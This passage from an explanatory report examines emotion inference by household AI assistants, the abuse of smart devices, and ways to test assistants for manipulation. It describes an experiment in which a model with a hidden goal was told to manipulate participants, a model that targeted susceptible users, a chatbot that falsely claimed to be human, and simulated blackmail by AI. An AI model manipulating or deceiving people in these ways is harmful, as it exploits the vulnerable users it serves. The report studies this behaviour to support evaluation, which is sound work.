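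The cases concern storage and access, not emotion inference. They matter here because better models developed later can analyze a recording that a company keeps for years. They also show how a promise of deletion can fail, since a transcript may remain after the recording is deleted.

The plaintiffs in a private lawsuit against Google alleged that Google Assistant had recorded conversations without anyone saying the wake word and that Google had used the recordings to target advertisements. TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations* reports that Google agreed to pay $68 million while denying wrongdoing. The payment does not establish that the recordings affected any advertisements.

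### What outside observation cannot see

A researcher can open a smart speaker to find its microphones and can measure when it sends data. But researchers usually can't see what the company infers from that data, because the traffic is normally encrypted and most of the analysis takes place on the company's servers. A burst of data after someone speaks looks much the same whether the server transcribes the words, estimates the person's mood or does both. The company can also change its software the day after an audit, or test a new sales tactic on 1% of customers, in which case researchers may never encounter it.

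Timing is particularly hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes an offer on 30% of the evenings when a parent is exhausted and on 20% of other evenings. Over 100 evenings, 20 of them exhausted, the family would hear about 6 offers on exhausted evenings and 16 on the rest. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 80) = 0.11

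The difference is only 0.10, less than the standard error of about 0.11, so the family could not tell the pattern from chance. Data from 100 such families would reduce the standard error to about 0.011 and make the pattern obvious. The company has the record of offers for all those homes, but the families would have to pool theirs and would need notes on which evenings they were exhausted.

Even then, they would know only that offers and exhaustion tended to coincide. If exhausted parents more often ask the assistant to order dinner, and it makes an offer with every order, the same pattern would appear without the assistant inferring anything about how they feel.

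## Interviews and case reports on control and dependence at home

Independent tests rarely show what a company does with its inferences about people, but those who live with household devices can describe what has happened to them. In the cases of control that researchers have collected through interviews, the person using a device against someone is usually a partner, employer or relative who has the password, not the manufacturer.

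A single reliable account can establish that something happens, and often how, but a small sample can easily miss a problem. If one home in twenty had a problem, a random sample of 19 people from different homes would include nobody affected 38% of the time (0.95^19 = 0.38).

### What people want to know about emotion inference

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans who had owned smart home devices and used chatbots. The researchers showed them a specification that combined the features of five home robots on sale. To make participants take the product seriously, the researchers said they were gathering opinions for a robot company. Most participants had little or no experience of such robots, so their answers are mainly predictions.

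Almost all the interviewees raised privacy or security worries before the interviewers mentioned either subject. About half worried about sound and video, but only a few worried about inference. One woman had looked at what Google knew about her and found it "a little bit creepy", because she had never told Google some of it. She expected a robot to infer even more.

Some participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was collecting data. A few wanted to review and delete the data, or to cover or unplug the sensors. Bell and colleagues extend these wishes to emotion, recommending that manufacturers clearly indicate when a robot is inferring emotion and let people review and delete the results or turn the inference off. This extension is sensible, but the participants were talking about data in general. Some had also given up on controlling their data, and one called data collection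 "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies". People who feel that way may never look for an off switch, so it matters whether emotion inference is on by default.

A representative survey gives a better idea of how common such worries are. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports the answers of 2,068 British adults. A polling company questioned them in the summer of 2022, according to McStay and Bakir's *Emotional AI Survey, UK*. One question described a toy that interprets emotion in a child's voice and tries to cheer up a sad child. 38% of respondents were comfortable with the toy, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% were unsure, but 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise.

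People may well like a toy and distrust the company behind it, but the survey's wording probably widened the gap. The statement about comfort also said that the toy sounded like fun, while the one about data mentioned advertisers trying to sell the child more toys. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a later survey of nearly 600 Americans, which found low comfort with emotion inference in all 11 settings it covered, including children's toys and health care, the most accepted setting.

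### Confiding in a companion

People who already have an AI companion can better say what they would tell one. For *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) recruited 17 such people from Reddit. Twelve described the companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants kept a diary, often with photographs, of everyday situations in which they could imagine the companion appearing through mixed-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's surroundings. In interviews, the researchers used pictures of the companion in those places to prompt discussion.

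Several participants expected to disclose more to a companion they could see. One compared it to "a real friend rather than a voice on your phone". Another thought that emotional harm might fade, but that information he had disclosed could "affect you forever", for example through blackmail. Chen and colleagues attribute this fear only to him, and he may have had a human blackmailer in mind. The blackmail by AI models described earlier took place in simulations.

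Participants also worried about a more ordinary kind of leak, in which the companion reveals private information to somebody else who asks. One man would let it tell a visitor whether he was home, but nothing more complicated. Another expected it to ask his permission before answering private questions. The same problem could arise with a kitchen speaker that remembers conversations, if a mother asks it why her son has been so quiet.

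The participants had mixed expectations about dependence. One woman thought a visible companion might make her want to see other people less. One man thought real relationships would seem flawed by comparison, but also that a companion could help people who struggle socially to practise conversation. Some users of an existing companion service, Character.AI, have posted on a forum about anxiety and low mood during outages, though people who post during an outage are probably among the most attached.

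People also reveal a great deal about their circumstances to AI companions. In May 2026, 67% of American companion users said they had used one for health or lifestyle advice, 41% for finances and 31% for family issues, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. These figures don't show that users depend on the advice, because they would include someone who asked about a mortgage only once.

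### Partners who control the devices

The best-documented coercion through household devices is carried out by people. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed three survivors of abuse by a partner and 17 advocates who support survivors. They described 39 cases involving internet-connected devices. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees had encountered hidden cameras in a victim's home, and 11 had encountered abusers spying through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about.

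One abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the victim would be at the grocery store, then confronted them there. Another changed the code on a shared smart lock to keep the victim out of their own home. In a third case, flickering lights stopped the victim from sleeping, and changes to the heating raised the energy bill. Even without a camera, some abusers could tell from the log of a garage door or burglar alarm when a partner left or came home.

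Abusing household devices in these ways doesn't take much skill. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) had people explore household devices to see which abusive uses they would discover, and participants at every level of expertise concentrated on non-technical ones. Leonie Tanczer, a researcher at University College London, told ITPro (*How tech traps domestic abuse victims*) that an abuser can buy an Amazon Echo, set it up and monitor the household as the legitimate account holder. Abusers have also used a wide range of devices. *Abuse Vectors*, an analysis of web pages about this kind of abuse, identified 32.

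Victims often struggle to prove the abuse. One advocate described a woman whose partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat that kept no record of who had changed the temperature. Another survivor's partner denied that he could view their video doorbell on his phone until the survivor found the phone in the list of authorised devices. He could also have deleted the log of his viewing. Victims who still live with the abuser have very few options, because unplugging or resetting a device can lead to more abuse.

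The advocates had over 148 years of combined experience, so they could describe patterns as well as single cases. But they mostly worked in the American Midwest and met only people who had sought help. Stephenson and colleagues therefore can't say how many households are affected. Even a complete count of cases known to advocates would miss people who never discover the surveillance.

### What automatic summaries would add

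The abusers in these cases didn't need software that infers moods, but they did need time to watch the recordings. A camera that records ten hours a day produces 70 hours of video a week. An automatic summary, like those Google already offers for its home cameras, reduces that to a few minutes of reading, so a controlling husband who would never have watched the whole week could still check on his wife.

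He could also learn things from a summary of moods that he might miss on the video. If it showed that she had been low since Sunday, he might choose that evening to talk her out of seeing her sister. If the device also summarised conversations, "moving house" could appear as a theme before she had told him she was leaving, and he could empty the joint account first. The summary could be useful to him without being very accurate, as a detector can be to a seller.

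However, mistakes would harm the victim much more than they harm a customer who receives an irrelevant offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera summarises 40 clips a day and wrongly reports an unfamiliar man in one of every 200. It would report a nonexistent visitor about once every five days. A jealous husband would treat each report as evidence, and his wife would have to prove that nobody had come.

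Domestic workers provide the closest evidence on how people experience such analysis. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom who had worked around AI cameras or speakers and also had smart devices in their own homes. Some live-in workers feared that employers would use a camera's crying detection to measure how quickly they responded to a baby. One said a camera had turned towards her while she was holding a crying child, and she felt it was "watching what kind of person I am, not just what I do".

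The workers feared that employers would judge them by these alerts, but He and colleagues do not report any employer dismissing someone because of one. A nanny described an earlier job in which her employer saw on an ordinary camera that a colleague was using a phone, slapped the colleague and demanded to check the phone. When the employer later asked for the nanny's own phone, she handed it over immediately.

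Other workers saw advantages in cameras, such as footage that could settle a disagreement about what had happened with a child. The researchers did not interview employers or inspect the devices, so they could not check whether any employer used crying alerts to judge staff.

### People who never agreed

About one in three American adults has a smart speaker, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Whoever sets one up normally accepts the terms and chooses the settings for everyone within range. A dinner guest may not know the device is there, and a live-in nanny may know but be unable to object. Several workers whom He and colleagues interviewed feared losing their job, visa or future placements if they objected. Employment contracts might mention only "CCTV", even when the cameras could also detect and classify sounds.

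Household devices can also keep a person's data after the relationship that gave them access to the home has ended. One worker found a predecessor's details on an employer's smart speaker and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?"

Families and tenants face similar problems. The father of one domestic worker held the only administrator account for the family's cameras, so he alone could delete or share the recordings. In *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), young women living alone in China describe smart locks whose main account belonged to a landlord, a roommate or a rental platform. The account holder could read the log of when the women came and went, or create a new password for the door.

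These cases show a problem with the controls that Bell and colleagues recommend. Letting people review inferred emotions works well when the reader is the person described. On a shared account, a husband can also read the list of his wife's moods, which she needs to keep from him. Separate profiles would help only if the device reliably recognised who was speaking and the husband could not open his wife's profile.

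Deletion and activity logs involve a similar trade-off. If anyone in the home can delete recordings, a guest can remove a private conversation, but an abuser can also destroy evidence. A log of who changed the thermostat could help a victim prove harassment, but it could also show the abuser when she was at home. Turk and Hutchings conclude that access control and logging both need redesigning to protect people from domestic abuse, and that the alternatives also have drawbacks. A physical switch that anyone in the room can use avoids some of these problems, though an abuser may demand to know why somebody used it.

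### Children and AI toys

Most participants in Bell and colleagues' study had at least one privacy or security concern about a child being a robot's main user. One mother worried that it would record her daughter getting changed. Another parent did not want to buy a child "a robot friend" in place of human ones. Parental controls were the most common request among those who worried about children, and one man wanted the robot to request permission before using his child's image.

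Parental control can become surveillance. Some employers asked domestic workers to review what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to AI speakers. One worker felt this intruded on the child's privacy as well as her own. A child who tells a toy about being unhappy at home may not expect an adult to read the conversation.

Incidents with toys have so far mainly involved poor security and unsuitable answers. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that CloudPets, a brand of internet-connected soft toys, had left about two million voice messages between children and their families exposed online. In 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model. The bear told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail, and its maker suspended sales. Because the testers were adults, the test showed what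 the bear could say to a child but not how often it had done so. Neither incident required the toy to infer how a child felt.

PIRG also found that some AI toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave, much like the companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye. Children may find such pleas particularly hard to resist from a physical object. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which children felt significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen.

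Attachment to a robot can also help children. Bell and colleagues describe a study in a Japanese elementary school where children formed social bonds with a humanoid robot over several weeks. In another study they describe, children were more willing to communicate in a foreign language with a robot that gave timely feedback and emotional support. Teachers or researchers are normally present in studies like these, whereas a child may be alone with a toy in a bedroom for hours.

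A toy that monitors a child can also put pressure on the parents. Before the British survey, the researchers showed focus groups an invented dinosaur toy that responded to a child's emotions and offered parenting advice. One woman said that a parent would feel inadequate if the toy reported that their child needed more of something. A man suspected that the toy would look for signs of difficulty, such as stuttering, so that the company could sell another product. A company could do this with only a rough guess about the child, provided the parent was worried.

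### Older people and companion devices

Most of Bell and colleagues' participants were comfortable buying a robot for an elderly relative, and about half thought it would provide companionship. One man liked the idea of a "watchdog" that would notify the family if anything happened to his mother. But most participants were under 65, and his mother might feel differently about being watched. A woman who worried about older people's data said "they don't always know when they're being swindled".

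The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Paro, a robot seal. Bell and colleagues cite research in care facilities, where regular contact with Paro reduced older people's loneliness and improved their mood. They also cite later work that found psychological benefits for people with dementia. Care facilities have staff on hand, so the results may not apply to people who live alone. Paro responds to touch and sound but doesn't hold conversations, so a device can comfort people without collecting private information about them.

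A talking companion can do much more harm to someone whose judgement is impaired. In 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive difficulties after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and later died of his injuries. The chatbot ran in a messaging app, not on a household device, and it did not need to detect his condition to mislead him. A single case is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot's false claim to be human can persuade a vulnerable person to leave home.

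Older people may also have little say over who receives their data. University College Dublin describes a survey about home-care robots in which 80% of respondents would share their health data with healthcare professionals, but fewer than half felt comfortable sharing it with robotics companies. A companion device may send data to its manufacturer and alerts to the relative who set it up. A son who is alerted when his mother falls can get help quickly, but if the same account lets him read her conversations, he can also find out that she is thinking of changing her will.

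## How to test an assistant for inference and manipulation

Case reports reach researchers only after something has gone wrong, so a company or regulator needs an experiment to catch manipulation before a device goes on sale. The experiment must measure both what the assistant tries and what people do as a result. The largest such experiment so far tested a chatbot, but much of its design would also work for a household device.

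### The 10,101-person study

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results in March 2026. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each study, they randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. Two groups had a typed conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The third group read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

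Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. For participants who started at 50 or already leaned the model's way, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For participants who leaned the other way, the researchers counted the belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint.

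Participants could then act on their opinion. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or a local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to keep an extra bonus or stake it on the same mix. In the health studies, they could trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply of a food supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so afterwards.

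The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Subject | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
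| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Policy | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Finance | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Health | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Committed money | Policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where it changed beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus. In public policy it changed beliefs and won signatures, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. The health results were weaker and mixed. The model flipped more beliefs than the cards did only when it was told to manipulate, and with the hidden goal alone it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Neither version significantly affected what people did about their health.

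The cards explain part of the difference between health and finance. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and strengthened 58% of beliefs, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and strengthened 17%, so the model was compared with a much weaker baseline in finance. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it was given.

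Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A company that tested its assistant only on Americans could easily misjudge how it affects its Indian customers.

### Why counting manipulative tactics is not enough

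Akbulut and colleagues searched the model's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and making users doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

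Another language model did the labelling. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, judged against two human labellers. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the difficult replies agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. The cue rates are rough, so their exact values are uncertain, but the large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real.

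The model used cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, yet on public policy it was not significantly better at changing beliefs, winning signatures or raising donations. The instructions helped on one of the four outcomes in finance and two in health. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people and institutions. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt because the person has already said no, but they make it hard to defend a safety test that only counts tactics.

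Looking only at outcomes can also mislead. The study had no group that talked to an honest adviser, so it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument. A model that made a fair case for the risky fund might have persuaded as many people. Changing someone's choice is also not always harmful. A staked bonus could double, stay the same or halve. If those results were equally likely, a staked dollar would return $1.17 on average, and a person the model persuaded to stake it would have made a reasonable choice.

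The study's bigger gaps for a household assistant are that the conversations were typed, the model received no sensor data, participants had no history with the model, and the researchers could not ethically expose them to real harm. Akbulut and colleagues list personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people as a subject for future work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and writes that Google DeepMind plans to study sound, video and images next.

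A three-part test for household assistants could fill much of the gap. It would measure what the assistant can infer, what it does with information about a person's vulnerability, and whether its inferences change what people do.

### Measuring what the sensors add

To test inference, researchers should compare the assistant's guesses with what household members report about themselves, since emotion benchmarks mostly record how people come across to strangers. They would ask people how they feel at random moments as well as when the assistant has flagged a state such as exhaustion. Asking only after flags would show how often the flags were right, but not how often the assistant missed someone who was exhausted.

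They would also need a baseline that uses no sensor data. Take the assistant that flagged 30 of 100 evenings and caught 12 of the parent's 20 exhausted ones, for an F1 of 0.48. Suppose that 11 of the 20 fell on a Thursday or Friday, and that the 100 evenings included 28 of those. A rule that flags every Thursday and Friday would have a precision of 11/28 and a recall of 11/20, and its F1 would be

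2 × 11 / (28 + 20) = 0.46

The microphone and the sleep data would then have added almost nothing to the information in a calendar. A fair baseline should also include the person's usual answer and their most recent one. The tests of OAK-Mind lacked this comparison.

Researchers should report results for later weeks in the same homes separately from results for new homes, and break both down by age, sex and language. They should also expect gaps in the answers. A parent too exhausted to cook is likely to ignore a questionnaire, so researchers would get the fewest answers on the evenings that matter. Asking again the next morning would fill some of the gaps, but those answers would rely on memory.

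A model that takes in sound can adjust its reply to a tired voice directly, so some assistants never produce a label such as "exhausted". Researchers could ask such a model to estimate how tired the speaker is, or train a small classifier on its internal values. Poor results from both methods would not show that the assistant ignores tiredness, because it may be responding to the voice in a way that neither method detects.

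### Giving the assistant a known vulnerability

The second part of the test supplies the fact instead of requiring the assistant to infer it, because even an assistant that infers badly can learn about a vulnerability when somebody mentions it. Researchers write pairs of situations that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the parent slept three hours or eight, and run each pair with and without a sales goal. They should present the same detail as a spoken remark, a tired voice and a sleep log, since a model that is careful with a plain statement may be less careful with a hint.

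Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant uses pressure in the following shares of its replies:

| | No sales goal | Sales goal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested parent | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Exhausted parent | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The sales goal makes the assistant pushier with everyone, but the increase is 17 points larger with exhausted parents. That difference measures targeting, and Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of measure. The 30% alone would mix targeting with general pushiness.

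Scoring only the eight cues would miss some of what matters in a home. For example, an assistant that politely offers a meal kit at 9:40 p.m., only on nights after broken sleep, may use none of them. So the scoring also has to cover whether and when the assistant made an offer, and whether it left out a cheaper option or the cancellation terms. Different treatment is not in itself a failure, because a good assistant might notice that someone is exhausted and wait until morning to make its offer.

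Situations other than sales are also worth testing. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, a forum post by one tester, describes 14 scripted scenarios run on eight models. All eight reinforced a user's compulsive checking, and seven accepted the role of sole support for a user in crisis. One person's scripts are weak evidence about the models, but both scenarios are easy to adapt to a home. For example, an assistant connected to the front door could reinforce compulsive checking by truthfully telling someone with an anxiety disorder 12 times in a night that the door is locked.

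### Hiding the inferred state at random

Neither part shows that the inference gives anyone power over a person. To test that, researchers have to run the sensors and estimate the person's state in every home, but withhold the estimate from a randomly chosen half of the assistants. If people accept more offers when the assistant has the estimate, the estimate caused the increase, because the two groups are otherwise the same on average.

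Removing the estimate is a flawed control because the assistant might then make fewer offers, or speak differently since its instructions mention an estimate it never receives. A better control gives the assistant an estimate from another household, so that it sees "exhausted" just as often but at the wrong times. The headset experiment by Wei and colleagues lacked this control. If a model reacts to the voice itself, researchers could replace the recording with the same words in a neutral synthetic voice.

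Acceptance of an offer is a poor measure of harm on its own, because an exhausted parent may have good reasons to want a meal kit more than a rested one does. Researchers could ask people in advance what they would want to buy and on what terms, then check whether they accepted something else. They could also ask again after a night's sleep, and count cancellations over the following month. If using the inference raised both sales and regret, that would be good evidence of manipulation, but if people remained glad they had bought, the assistant might only have become better at detecting when help was welcome.

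### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that 30% of people accept an offer when the assistant has no useful estimate, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 33%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of finding a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.960 and 0.842 of the normal distribution. The number of people in each arm is then

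n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The whole experiment needs about 7,520 people. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small effects become expensive very quickly:

| Acceptance without the estimate | With the estimate | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |
| 30% | 33% | about 3,760 |
| 30% | 31% | about 33,300 |
| 6% | 7% | about 9,540 |

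The last row uses the earlier figures for a mediocre detector of exhaustion. A company with millions of customers could run that experiment in an afternoon, but a university would struggle to.

The same arithmetic applies to donations in the Google DeepMind study. They rose from 12.1% with cards to 14.7% when the model had instructions to manipulate and 14.6% when it had only the hidden goal. Each group had about 1,200 people, but reliably detecting even the larger increase takes about 2,700 per group. The results are therefore not evidence that the model had no effect on donations.

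Repeated offers reduce the number of homes, though by less than one might hope, because one family's answers resemble each other. If each home receives m offers and the correlation between its answers is ρ, researchers who assign whole homes to an arm must multiply the number of offers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 offers per home and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, and each arm needs

3,760 × 4.8 / 20 ≈ 900 homes

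or about 1,800 in all. Randomising by evening within each home is much cheaper. Every family then serves as its own comparison, the factor falls to 1 − ρ = 0.8, and about 300 homes are enough. But an assistant that learned on Tuesday that the parent was exhausted may still act on it on Wednesday, when it is supposed to know nothing. Researchers would have to clear its memory of the estimate each night, which makes the test cheaper and also less like a product that remembers a family for years. They would probably want both designs.

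### Consent and risk

The Google DeepMind study deceived its participants about the funds, the supplements and the purpose of the conversation. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the study, and every participant was debriefed with a video and a compulsory quiz. With these safeguards, the deception is defensible when it involves ten minutes and a few dollars, but it would be much harder to defend in a study that used sensors in someone's kitchen for months.

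A company that already acts on inferred states can switch the feature off for a random half of its customers, which measures the feature's effect without exposing anyone to a new risk. An outside team that has to build the feature first would expose people to a new risk, but it could limit the harm by offering only useful, inexpensive products and refunding every purchase at the end. Every adult in the home should consent, not only the account holder, and anyone should be able to stop the sensing without giving a reason, because a controlling partner could also misuse the study's data.

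Consent makes the measurement less accurate, because people who know that a device is estimating their mood may guard against its offers. Researchers would have to describe the sensing fully but leave the exact comparison vague until the debriefing. No ethics board should let researchers offer bets to a gambling addict or test appeals to guilt on someone recently bereaved. The experiment would therefore exclude the people most at risk, and would probably underestimate the effect on them. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to study higher-stakes conversations ethically, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

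### Where simulated users help

Simulated users are well suited to the second part of the test, because a language model can play a widower a thousand times without anyone getting hurt. But simulating users changes the behaviour being measured. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with language models, the share of Gemini's replies that contained a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only the hidden goal. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. In a further set of simulated conversations, where Gemini had only to help the user decide, 1.9% of replies contained a cue.

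The ranking of the conditions stayed the same, although the percentages changed. It is therefore reasonable to use simulations to show that one version of an assistant is more manipulative than another, or that a sales goal makes an assistant more manipulative. Simulations cannot replace people in the third part, because a simulated parent may not respond to an offer as a real, tired parent would.

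### Searching for rare targeting

An assistant may behave well with nearly everyone, like the trained model that exploited only the 2% of users who were susceptible. If a fraction p of conversations contains the behaviour, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant manipulates the user in 2% of conversations, researchers need to sample 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is one in a thousand, they need 2,995. Collecting that many is easy, but a reader still has to recognise the manipulation, which is hard because a friendly offer to a tired person looks much like a friendly offer to anyone else.

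A more promising test is to change one detail about the user at a time and check whether the assistant's behaviour shifts. The details should include some that seem irrelevant, since one model in the simulations learned to pick out susceptible users by their liking for red. Testing 200 details at a 5% significance threshold would make about ten appear to matter by chance alone, but retesting those on fresh conversations would remove most of them. An assistant might also push only people who are both short of sleep and behind on their bills. Such combinations are harder to test because 200 details form 19,900 pairs.

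No test before launch will cover every situation, so an auditor should also examine what the assistant does afterwards. The auditor can use the company's records to check whether offers cluster on evenings when its software had estimated that people were exhausted, a pattern that a single family could never detect. This works only if the company keeps the estimates or reruns the software on stored data, which conflicts with the privacy advice to delete such data quickly. Keeping data from only a small sample of consenting homes would be a reasonable compromise.

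### How developers' frameworks treat manipulation

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new "critical capability level" covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Before releasing a model that reaches such a level, Google requires a documented case that safeguards have made the risk manageable.

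Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The test was an earlier, smaller version of the 10,101-person study, with 610 participants in the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective at changing what people believed or did. The test was too small for that comparison to be very reassuring. The manipulative condition had 421 participants in total. Even if that many people had talked to each model, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about ten percentage points or more on an outcome near 50%.

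Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still describes the manipulation level as exploratory. It adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks from weapons and the loss of control over AI, but not from manipulation. That is unfortunate for household assistants, whose likely harms are of the less extreme kind. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

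Outside tests can give different results from those a developer reports. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro says that external testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would comply with requests to persuade people of harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The two tests used different prompts and standards, so both results may be correct. Neither measured whether the responses would have persuaded anybody.

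OpenAI moved in the opposite direction to Google. Its Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion in text. In April 2025 it removed the category, saying it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This may be reasonable, because persuasion does its damage gradually and a single threshold before release may be the wrong tool. But without a threshold, the company has no obligation to hold a model back if it does badly on a persuasion test.

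The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly makes up for this. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A developer could therefore find a high rate of manipulative tactics, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, and still conclude that the risk was acceptable.

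Some developers now regularly cover manipulation in their safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on it, with a section on independent external testing.

All of these documents assess a model, but the risk in a home depends on the product built around the model. A speaker company could license a model that has passed every test, connect it to a sleep sensor and three years of family conversations, and instruct it to sell subscriptions. The company that adds the sensors and the sales goal would have to run the three-part test itself or let someone else do so.

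## Technical limits on inference and how well they work

Tests can show that an assistant exploits exhausted parents. A company could also build the assistant so that it never learns who is exhausted, or can't use that information to sell things. Engineers can place such limits at any stage between the sensor and the sales offer.

Research on privacy in emotion recognition rarely tries to prevent the inference of emotions. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical fixes. Thirty-nine described the input, such as faces or voices, as sensitive. Only six considered the inferred emotion itself, and two tried to prevent the inference. A popular method was federated learning, in which each device trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. This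 keeps recordings off the company's servers, but the finished model can still infer that a customer is sad.

### At the sensor

A device without a camera can't film a face whatever software it runs, but a software update can change what an existing camera does. Apple's HomeView display has a camera for video calls and face recognition. Mangalam (2026), in *Apple might be turning its HomeView into a security camera*, reports signs in the display's software that the camera could also detect motion and record video. A family that accepted the camera for calls could end up with a security camera.

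Many smart speakers have a button that turns off the microphones, and some displays have a shutter for the lens. Both work well for a private conversation. But a speaker can't detect its wake word with the microphones off, so people who want to use it have to leave them on. *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes MicShield, a research system that blocks recording except when somebody is giving the speaker a command. It would keep arguments and phone calls out of the recording, but the command still carries the person's tone of voice.

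Another option is a sensor that collects less detail. Aqara's FP400 tracks up to ten people at once without identifying them, according to the *Weekly Roundup*, a blog by the maker of the Controller for HomeKit app. This gives no anonymity to someone who lives alone, and little to someone whose routine differs from the rest of the family's, such as the only one who gets up at three every morning.

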